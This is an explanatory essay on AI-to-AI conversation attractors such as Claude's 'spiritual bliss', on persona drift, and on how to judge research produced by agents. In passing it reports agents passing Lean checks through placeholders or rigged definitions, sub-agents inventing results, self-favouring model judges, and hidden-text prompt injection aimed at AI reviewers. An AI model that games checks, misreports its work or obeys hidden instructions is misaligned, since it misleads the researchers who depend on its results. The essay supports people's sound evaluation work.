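Suppose one model suggests that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The other finds that n = 40 gives 41 × 41, and they start looking for the conditions under which such formulas fail. They are developing an idea, because each message improves on an earlier one for a reason. If they move from primes to music to gardening and nothing carries over, they are wandering. If every message after a certain point praises the beauty of numbers in much the same words, the conversation has settled. An attractor is a style or subject that a model's conversations settle into from many starting points, so one repetitive transcript doesn't show that a model has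 one.

### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports the company's tests of that model, describes the best-known attractor. Anthropic connected two instances and gave them little more than an instruction such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon discussed consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, in increasingly spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or messages that did little more than mention silence.

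Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that explored consciousness or existence, not the share that ended in bliss. Ko and Geiping apply it to the whole progression in their summary of earlier work, but Anthropic gave no exact figure for the ending.

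When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. The long transcripts therefore exist partly because a program kept requesting messages after the conversation had reached a natural end. But in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations also reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases.

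### Later models settle differently

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations for each of several models. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Most common subject | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji back and forth (57%) |
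| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's count, the bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation of models. The newer models still settled into patterns, but different ones. In one conversation, two instances of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it, said goodbye repeatedly and finally exchanged emoji. In some conversations, the models began by inventing a small task for themselves but abandoned it within a few turns.

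Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 list no section on these conversations, so they don't show whether the pattern has changed again.

Other companies' models can reach a similar state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual or symbolic language within the first half of the conversation, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

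The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's, but the two studies counted different things. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet, meditative endings, and they may have encouraged these by telling the models to follow whatever "calls to you" and to engage "authentically". Sonnet 4.5 itself classified the endings.

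Conversations that didn't reach bliss weren't necessarily more productive. One pair of GPT-4.1 nano instances moved from a poem to a myth and then to advice on laying out a PDF. A Grok conversation began with how ideas pass between disciplines and became a commentary on an imaginary lawsuit, in which successive messages opened with the same words and moved on to the next hearing or appeal. The judge rating the conversations classified this one as "initialization", the first of six phases, because the phases measure progress towards bliss and can miss other fixed patterns.

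### Small tendencies that grow

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander proposes a reason why conversations between Claude instances turn to consciousness and bliss. An image generator may have a tendency towards diversity that is too slight to notice in one picture, but if it repeatedly makes a new picture from its last one, the tendency grows until the result is a caricature. Alexander suggests that Claude has a slight tendency to talk about these subjects, which grows as each instance builds on what the other has just written.

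Suppose that 1% of the first message is spiritual language, and that each message contains 1.2 times as much as the one before. After n more messages, the share is

1% × 1.2ⁿ.

Suppose a tendency makes up 1% of a model's first message, and each message contains 1.2 times as much of it as the last. Its share would be 3.6% seven messages later, 13% after 14, 38% after 20 and about 95% after 25, when growth must soon stop because the share can't exceed 100%. A reader would hardly notice the tendency in a single answer, but it would take up most of the text by the end of a long conversation. If each message instead contained 0.9 times as much as the last, the share would fall to about 0.1% after 20 messages. Two models with almost identical first messages could therefore produce very different text later in the conversation.

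The gradual change in Claude's conversations fits this explanation, as does the lack of spiritual language in conversations that ended early. There is also evidence that a second model is unnecessary. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), a single model that keeps attending to its own processing also produces structured reports of experience. Descriptions of this state were more similar across model families than descriptions of any control state. But the prompts led the models to the subject, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a small tendency can grow by itself. Ko and Geiping cite a simpler case in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own text ended up alternating between two versions.

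Not every tendency keeps growing. When Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model discuss a policy in neutral roles, the copies' opinions leveled off instead of becoming more and more extreme. The theory needs to explain why spiritual language would keep growing when opinions do not. It also doesn't explain why the newest Claude models still settle after the bliss ending has disappeared. Perhaps a different tendency now grows, or perhaps models without a task tend to repeat themselves whatever they start with. One could test the theory directly by removing the spiritual language from one message halfway through a conversation. If the theory is right, the share of spiritual language should drop and then start growing again from the lower level.

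### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the character its developer trained it to have. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues measured this drift using the numbers a model computes as it writes. They identified a direction in these numbers that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona. They then tested which of 15,000 user messages predicted movement along this direction in the next reply.

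Requests for technical explanations, corrections or help with a well-defined task kept models close to the assistant persona. Models drifted from it when users asked them to reflect on their own processes, describe what their experience was like or write in a particular voice, and when users revealed emotional distress.

Claude's conversations with itself often begin with such questions. In a typical opening, Mythos Preview asks the other instance what its experience is like and requests an unrehearsed answer. The instances may therefore push each other away from their usual persona, with no user to bring them back by asking for something practical. Ko and Geiping also cite a study in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

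This could explain why the conversations leave the ordinary assistant style, but not where they end up. A conversation can drift from that style without settling into a pattern, or settle into one while the assistant persona stays intact, as when two models keep offering each other help with a document.

### Measuring where conversations end

Ko and Geiping used their debates between a supporter and an opponent to test whether different models have their own attractors. Each debate lasted 20 turns and covered one of 20 controversial social and policy questions. The two sides were either instances of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed pairs). Both sides received the same reference arguments, so neither had private information.

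A separate program converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers. For each topic, the researchers subtracted the average embedding of all its messages, leaving mainly the differences between models, roles and styles. They treated the final messages of a model's debates as its endpoints. If a model's endpoints on many topics lie close together and far from other models' endpoints, the model may have an attractor of its own.

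The basin separation score measures this. A basin is the region that contains a model's endpoints. For model A,

S(A) = distance² to the nearest other model / spread of A,

where the numerator is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the closest other model, and the spread is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own center. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take the fact that every score is above one as evidence that the basins are separate.

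But the score is above one for any two models whose endpoints vary at all. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance D² between their centers. The score is therefore

S(A) = 1 + (spread of B + D²) / spread of A,

where B is the closest other model. Suppose both models' endpoints lie at 0 and 2 on a line. Each group has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between them is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4, or 2. The score is 2, even though the groups are identical. Scores such as Nemotron's 1.50 and Grok's 1.55 therefore don't establish separation, and a high score can also come from a neighbor with widely scattered endpoints.

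Ko and Geiping's other checks are more convincing. When they repeated selected debates three times with different random seeds, each model returned to a similar region. In the control experiment with two neutral discussants, models that began from the same opening still moved to different regions, so the assigned disagreement does not explain the pattern.

### Which models influence their partners

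In mixed pairs, a model usually ended closer to its partner than it would have by talking to itself. Ko and Geiping measured this with pair contraction:

C = 1 − (distance between the models in the mixed debate / distance between their self-play endpoints).

If two models end 10 units apart after separate self-play debates and 6 units apart after debating each other, C is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4, which means they have closed 40% of the distance. If they instead end 11 units apart after debating each other, C is −0.1.

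Across 17 pairings, partners closed an average of 23.6% of the distance between their styles, so they influenced each other but mostly kept their own. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0% of theirs, while the distance between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash grew by 1.3%.

Contraction doesn't show which model moved. To measure that, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and calculated how far along it the model had moved, as a fraction of the line's length. They called this fraction the pull. Suppose model A's self-play endpoint is at 0 and model B's is at 10. If A ends at 1 and B at 7 when they talk to each other, the pull is 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B. The difference of 0.2 is A's dominance over B.

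Claude Haiku gave way least, with an average pull of 0.266. It dominated all five of its partners in the reported pairings, with dominance ranging from 0.538 over Nemotron to only 0.042 over Qwen 3.5. Nemotron had an average pull of 0.588 and Gemini Flash 0.540. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665, but the reported pairings include it only once, against GPT-4o mini, so its result is weak evidence of how it would respond to other models.

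Some of the measured pull may be due to chance. Suppose two models usually end 10 units apart, but in one self-play debate the first model happens to end 5 units to the side of its usual place. If it then ends at its usual place in the mixed debate, the formula gives a pull of 0.2, even though its partner had no influence. Contraction is less prone to this error because chance affects the mixed and self-play distances alike.

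Ko and Geiping found separate evidence that Haiku influences its partners when they had another language model score each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku scored far higher than the other models for commenting on the conversation itself (0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5), and its partners made such comments more with Haiku than in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 instead made their partners more flattering. Anthropic's experiment supports the finding about Haiku's own behavior, since half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations with itself were mainly about the conversation.

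Embeddings are a poor measure of what a conversation has achieved. Two messages can be close because they share a tone and vocabulary, even if they reach opposite conclusions. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's messages became more similar to its opponents' while the two sides' positions stayed apart. Messages about the same idea may also be far apart, such as a plain statement of a theorem and a poem about it. The endpoints are single messages, so they don't show whether a model reached its conclusion by answering an objection or by repeating itself. The experiment provides good evidence that models have characteristic ways of talking, but little evidence about whether they develop ideas.

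### A forum for agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many different agents wrote millions of messages there, but they mostly responded to posts and seldom to each other's responses. This may have reduced any advantage Moltbook had in producing new ideas over two copies of one model talking to each other.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, but only 6.5% of comments received a reply. The first comment on a post typically arrived within 24 seconds. In a later collection of 11.25 million comments, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 93.4% responded directly to a post. More than half of all comments were on 0.16% of posts, where a few agents wrote short, formulaic replies. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the median agent contributed only four posts or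 comments.

An author can answer an objection only if a thread has at least a post, a comment and a reply to that comment. Only 6.6% of the comments in the largest collection could be such replies. That is still about 740,000 comments, so there may be valuable exchanges that don't show up in the averages. *Form Without Function* found one chain 48 levels deep, though a long chain may contain only repetition. The longest chains in the other two studies had five and seven levels.

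These counts don't show how much the agents wrote unprompted. A first comment after 24 seconds suggests that software responded automatically, but a person may have told the agent beforehand what to promote or which character to play. Researchers would need to see the instructions each agent was given to separate the agents' choices from their owners'.

Few comments received replies, which makes it less likely that ideas developed within threads, but reply counts can't show whether they developed across threads. An agent could read an argument in one thread and improve it in a new post without replying to anyone. To find such cases, researchers would have to follow particular claims over time and check whether later versions addressed objections to earlier ones.

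### Whether such talk can be inquiry

Language models learn to continue human text, which is one reason to doubt that these conversations are inquiry. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes their behavior as role play and notes that Claude 3 needed only modest coaxing to discuss spiritual themes. On this view, two models that describe their awakening are continuing a familiar kind of human writing, not trying to find anything out. Many Claude Opus 4 conversations end with Sanskrit and Buddhist themes, which fits this view well.

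However, an objection, like a proof, can be good even if its author understood nothing, so a philosopher could use one from a transcript without deciding whether the models were only imitating people. This defense applies only where a reader has something to assess. A discussion of whether models can report their own states accurately might contain a good argument, even if the models later exchange spiral emoji, which make no claim.

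Talking can also change models' answers without giving them better reasons. After conversations with another instance, the six models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed tended to agree more often that truth is relative and that nature is conscious, and to endorse mechanistic explanations less often, although the conversations introduced no new evidence. Reflection alone can justify a change of mind, but a short prompt about mindfulness and compassion also made models more likely to endorse the first two views. The tone of the conversations may therefore have mattered more than the arguments. This part of the survey included only one conversation per model.

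### What prevents the settling

Starting with a concrete problem can keep a conversation from reaching the spiritual bliss state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues opened three DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!" and left the other instructions unchanged. None of the three reached the state, but all five that opened with "Hello!" did. If the opening made no difference and five of the eight conversations reached the state, the chance that they would be exactly those five is 1 in 56. However, the arithmetic conversations became drills, so the new opening may have replaced one fixed pattern with another.

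Giving models a goal does not always keep a conversation from ending in bliss, which happened in 13% of Claude Opus 4's safety tests. Goals that models invent for themselves seem even less reliable, because Mythos Preview soon dropped its own. Letting models end the conversation is a simpler way to prevent the last stage, though it doesn't help them develop an idea.

Assigning a model to disagree is not enough either. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models given opposing roles still ended in their characteristic styles. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions whichever side they were given, and some GPT models that began as opponents became more supportive. Pairing a model with one from another company only partly changed where the conversation ended. Grok kept its strong position, so the disagreement remained, but this doesn't show that either side learned from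 it.

The effects of tools and new information are less clear. The research communities that kept producing experiments for weeks had both, but they also had topics, reviewers and a duty to publish, so their success doesn't show which of these mattered. Ko and Geiping gave both sides the same arguments at the start and added nothing later. A more informative experiment would let two copies talk for 15 turns, then give one of them an unfamiliar paper or the means to run a calculation, while another pair continued without it. If new information prevents models from settling into a pattern, the first pair should use it to change or reject an earlier claim, rather than praise it and return to the same pattern.

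## How to judge a research result produced by agents

Whether a claim came from an idle conversation or a research project doesn't affect how good it is, so the same tests apply to both. A result can be good in at least four ways. It is correct if its claim is true, well supported if the accompanying evidence establishes the claim, new if nobody had found it before, and important if it changes what other people can do or have reason to believe.

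A result can have some of these qualities without the others. If an agent tests a method on data that contains the answers, the test is no evidence that the method works, even if it does. A careful experiment can also support a false claim because of an unlucky sample.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and in January 2026 AI systems proved an answer to number 728 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The check makes a mistake in the proof very unlikely, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem as posted was too vague to show what Erdős had meant to ask. Someone with a record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved looked for one here and found nothing. Yet *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the problem among minor ones that were solved with known methods.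 The Lean proof is strong evidence that the result is correct, and the failed search is weaker evidence that it is new, but neither shows that it is important.

| Quality | Best available test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Check the proof by machine or repeat the experiment independently | The claim may differ from the intended one |
| Support | Rerun the code and read the logs | A badly designed experiment gives the same numbers every time |
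| Novelty | Search the literature and ask specialists | Someone may have published the result under another name |
| Importance | Ask experts, then see whether others use the result | Experts disagree, and use may take years |

### What a proof assistant certifies

In mathematics, a machine can do most of the checking for correctness. The part of Lean that checks proofs is kept small so that people can audit it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a proof that passes and rests on no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Most of the effort goes into translating the proof into code, which took 17 hours for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Translation can be much harder in other fields because, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean.

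Agents can pass Lean's check without proving what they were supposed to prove. Lean has a placeholder that makes it assume a result, which lets mathematicians leave gaps while they work. In one case that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they relied on this placeholder. Such gaps are easy to find, since Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

A shortcut in a definition is harder to notice. Suppose agents have to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has managed. If they define "prime" to include every positive whole number, the proof takes one line, because n = 1 + (n−1). Lean accepts this proof and lists no unusual assumptions. Agents in a 2026 research swarm passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

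A statement can also be true because nothing meets its conditions, like a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd. Lean accepted such a statement in a project on the theory of gases and similar systems. A human reviewer then noticed that the class of functions in the statement contained only the zero function. To catch these mistakes, someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim. This takes far less time than checking the proof, because the statement is usually much shorter.

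Even a faithful translation of a problem may not capture the intended question. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as stated in the database, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But experts told Feng and colleagues that Erdős himself had stated it wrongly. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, left out Vaught's conjecture for a related reason. The conjecture says that, in one particular setting, no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. As stated, it follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no such size exists in any setting.

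Programs that check other kinds of results can have errors too. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built one to certify lower bounds in optimization, which are values that no solution can go below. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then audited the program and found that it had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. The audit removed the support for the rejected bounds without showing that any of them was false, which illustrates why correctness and support need separate tests.

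### Running the work again

Most research has no proof to check, but another agent can often repeat the calculations. In the system Fujimura describes, a research agent has 12 hours to choose a question, carry out the study on a laptop and write a draft. It must record its plans before the experiments and supply a program that regenerates every reported number. A reviewer built on another company's model then runs this program on a copy of the draft, checks that the plans came before the results, and looks for earlier work. The research agent then has two more hours to respond.

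The reviewer recomputed the results in all five first drafts and found problems of interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. A rerun alone would have missed these problems because it repeats any mistakes in the study's design.

Failures such as leaked data and selective reporting are far easier to detect from logs and code than from the paper alone, according to a study by Luo and colleagues that Fujimura cites. Suppose an agent tries 20 worthless changes to a program, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only the successful change may look sound, but a reader with the log can see that the agent tried 20.

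Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test in which automated verifiers checked work with planted faults. Verifiers with access to the execution logs caught nearly all the planted failures in running the code, but fewer of the mismatches between the paper and the code. In another project, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Those concerns would also need checking, since an agent can misunderstand a correct paper.

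Rerunning the work takes few resources for a study that fits on a laptop, but many more if it means training a large model again or repeating a laboratory experiment. It is also a stricter test than most human papers face. For a 2018 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, researchers requested the data and code behind a random sample of 204 *Science* papers and managed to reproduce only 26% of the papers.

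### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The same set of results can score differently on correctness, novelty and importance, as one screening of mathematical problems shows. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems still listed as open in a public database of Erdős's conjectures. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary mathematical language and then checks them itself. 212 answers passed this check. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates for specialists to examine.

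| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people marked definitely right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answers that seem to be new | 4 |

Of Aletheia's 200 answers, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, and 13 (6.5%) were also meaningful. The other 50 correct answers solved a problem Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the problem statement contained an error, but more often Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term. A perfect proof checker could have removed the 137 flawed answers but none of these 50.

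Even checking correctness took some judgment, because Aletheia's answers were not written in Lean. Four of five mathematicians accepted its original solution to problem 1051, but the fifth thought it relied too casually on "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from another run.

Novelty took the most work to establish. For five of the 13 meaningful answers, Aletheia had found a published solution. For four more, it had worked out a solution itself, but people later found that solution in the literature. Only four answers seemed to be new, and two of those solved just one part of a problem. The count of new answers had once been as high as nine, and every reduction came from problems with the literature, not mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists five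 new solutions and eight known ones, figures that apparently predate the last correction. It also warns against reading 13/700 as a success rate for proofs, since most of the 13 are not new proofs and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

In this database, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a version of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Other answers may be hard to find because nobody thought them worth publishing. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question.

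A search that finds most earlier work can still leave many old results labeled as new. Suppose 70 of 100 correct solutions already exist, and a search finds 80% of those. It removes 56, leaving 14 old solutions and 30 new ones, so almost a third of the apparently new results are old. Automated searches also miss earlier work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test in which 18 models often judged novelty correctly but gave good evidence much less often. In another test, ten systems found copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims spread across several earlier papers.

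Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a solution from its training text without citing the source. They read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it hadn't copied the four rediscovered solutions directly, but reading the logs can't rule out that the model learned them during training.

Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the four apparently new answers would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to problem 1051 was the most interesting, and people and AI later generalized it into a paper. The screening is good evidence that an agent can solve neglected problems cheaply, but weak evidence that it could solve problems that specialists have seriously tried and failed to solve.

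### Peer review

Peer reviewers are supposed to judge all four qualities, often in a few hours. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, all three would miss it 34% of the time.

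Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are compatible because the committees reject most submissions. For example, if each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree about 24, each has rejected 12 of the 24 papers the other accepted.

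When an AI-written paper is accepted, that is weak evidence that the system that wrote it can do research. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. Agents4Science accepted 48 of 315 submissions, about 15%, but that rate measures the conference's selectivity rather than the quality of the papers.

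Agents can write so many papers that an acceptance may be due to luck. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Acceptances are informative only if developers report every submission and any selection they made before submitting.

### Model judges

A model judge can score thousands of papers for very little money, so developers often use one when they run out of human reviewers. But models tend to favor their own outputs, according to research that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Suppose a judge scores its own model's papers half a point too high on a ten-point scale. If those papers average 7.4 and human papers average 7.1, the bias accounts for the model's entire lead. A judge from another company avoids this problem, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the paper. Because models can share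 mistakes, a panel of judges can have few independent votes.

Style can also affect a judge's scores. In the tests by the community of 936 agents, text-only judges could not detect scrambled words, so their scores had little to do with the argument. Researchers can measure the effect of style by having the same result written up in several styles and comparing the judge's scores.

An author can manipulate a judge more directly by hiding text in the submission, such as an instruction in white letters on a white page, which a person won't see but a model that reads the file will. A 2025 paper that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite shows that hidden text can influence AI reviewers. Giving the judge an image of each page would remove invisible text, but not an instruction disguised as part of the argument.

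In a 2026 study, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In another 2026 study, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had already passed automated review. AI reviewers are therefore more useful for finding specific faults that someone can verify than for deciding whether a paper is good.

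### Ideas before and after the experiment

Judging an idea is harder still, because nobody has yet seen whether it works. Fujimura summarizes research by Si and colleagues in which people rated ideas from language models as more novel than those from human experts, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

A research idea can look better as a proposal than after it is carried out, probably partly because a proposal lets readers imagine the details working out. An idea may also seem novel because other researchers tried it, failed and never published. Carrying out an idea reveals missing data, weak comparisons and effects too small to matter.

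This result makes several measures of collaboration less convincing. Google's Co-Scientist rates hypotheses in its tournament before anyone tests them, and Chen and colleagues had a model score proposals that nobody carried out. Such ratings can help researchers choose what to try first, but they don't show that a group's ideas lead to better research. Testing each idea may take weeks, so researchers could carry out a random sample of high-rated and low-rated ideas and see whether the ratings predicted which ones worked.

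### Shadow evaluation

The best judges of an open-ended result may be researchers who have just spent months on the same question. In a shadow evaluation, agents work on the question of an unpublished paper, and its authors grade the output. Because the paper is unpublished, the agents can't find its answer online or in their training data. Unlike in a rediscovery test, the graders can give credit for a good answer that differs from their own.

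Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data that models for making predictions from tables can handle reliably. The authors wrote the questions without suggesting any approaches.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. It could start sub-agents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it for NeurIPS. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, granted a 24-hour extension (included in the six days) and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no research advice.

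The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed that the agents had run real experiments using hundreds of hours of processor time, and thought the first hypotheses were similar to their own. But they found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported.

Most of the trouble began when the agents' first ideas ran into difficulty. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

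Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded to problems without new ideas, seldom abandoned a failing approach, used their resources badly and drifted away from their instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so it would have rejected them without review.

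Criticism from other agents didn't solve these problems. The reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later made. But the main agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the study. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. Since both papers were bad, the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers could recognize a good paper or would have rejected every paper.

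Checking simple facts worked better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. A group of agents may therefore be good at correcting false reports even if it is bad at changing direction.

To see whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This system, which also used several agents, found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, its experiments were too small, and it made no original contribution.

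The judges knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These biases are unlikely to explain such low scores, since the AI reviewers made many of the same objections. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody knows how many skilled researchers could have written an acceptable paper in six days. In a fairer test, another human team would attempt the same task, and the original authors would grade both papers without knowing which was which.

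Stronger models have appeared since. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53% and 65%. The models' developers reported the two higher scores themselves, and the tasks are more clearly defined than an open research question. The newer models might still fail a shadow evaluation, but their scores are a good reason not to assume so. Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up experiments with more papers and stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.

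Better organization might also improve results without a newer model. ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, beat published methods on 86 of 107 problems. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. But the problems came with datasets and automatic scores, so the system could measure its progress. Most of the evidence also comes from the system's developers.

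### What human review costs

The Erdős screening makes it possible to estimate how much human work lies behind each useful result. If reviewing one answer costs c, and a share y of the answers is useful, the cost per useful result is

c / y.

If 6.5% of answers are meaningful, people must review about 15 answers for each meaningful one. If four in 200 are new, they must review 50 for each new one. If every review takes ten hours, that is about 154 hours per meaningful answer and 500 per new one.

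Reviewing in stages reduces the reviewing time. Suppose someone spends one hour on each of the 212 answers, and specialists spend another ten hours on each of the 27 that remain. The total is 482 hours, or about 37 per meaningful answer and 120 per new one. But a quick first stage or an AI filter may discard good answers. Nobody knows how many correct solutions were among the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected.

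Running more agents doesn't reduce the work per useful result if the yield stays the same, because ten times as many answers would need ten times as much review. Better proof checking would help up to a point. If it had left only the 63 correct answers, people would still have had to review about five for each meaningful one and 16 for each new one. They would also have had to work out what Erdős meant and search the literature, which were the slowest parts.

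Other projects have similar backlogs. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that each of their 45 potential papers and eight experimental proposals would take three days to review. One person would need 159 working days, or more than seven months, to review them all. They also describe a system that collected about 6,500 possible problems from published papers. Its automatic grader selected 77 results, but experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one later turned out to be already known. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

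Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts audit a random sample of the results that AI reviewers have accepted and publish the error rate. Experts would not have to read everything, but they would need a large sample to show that errors are rare. If a share e of the accepted results is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1−e)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/e. After 30 checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. To be reasonably sure that it is below 1%, experts would need about 300 checks without an error. At three days per check, that would take one person around four years.

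When a program can check the results, 300 checks may take an afternoon. For results that need expert judgment, an audit of this size makes sense only if many people will rely on the same AI reviewer. The error rate also applies only to a particular model working on a particular kind of problem, so the experts would have to repeat the audit if either changed.

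## How to judge the discussion itself

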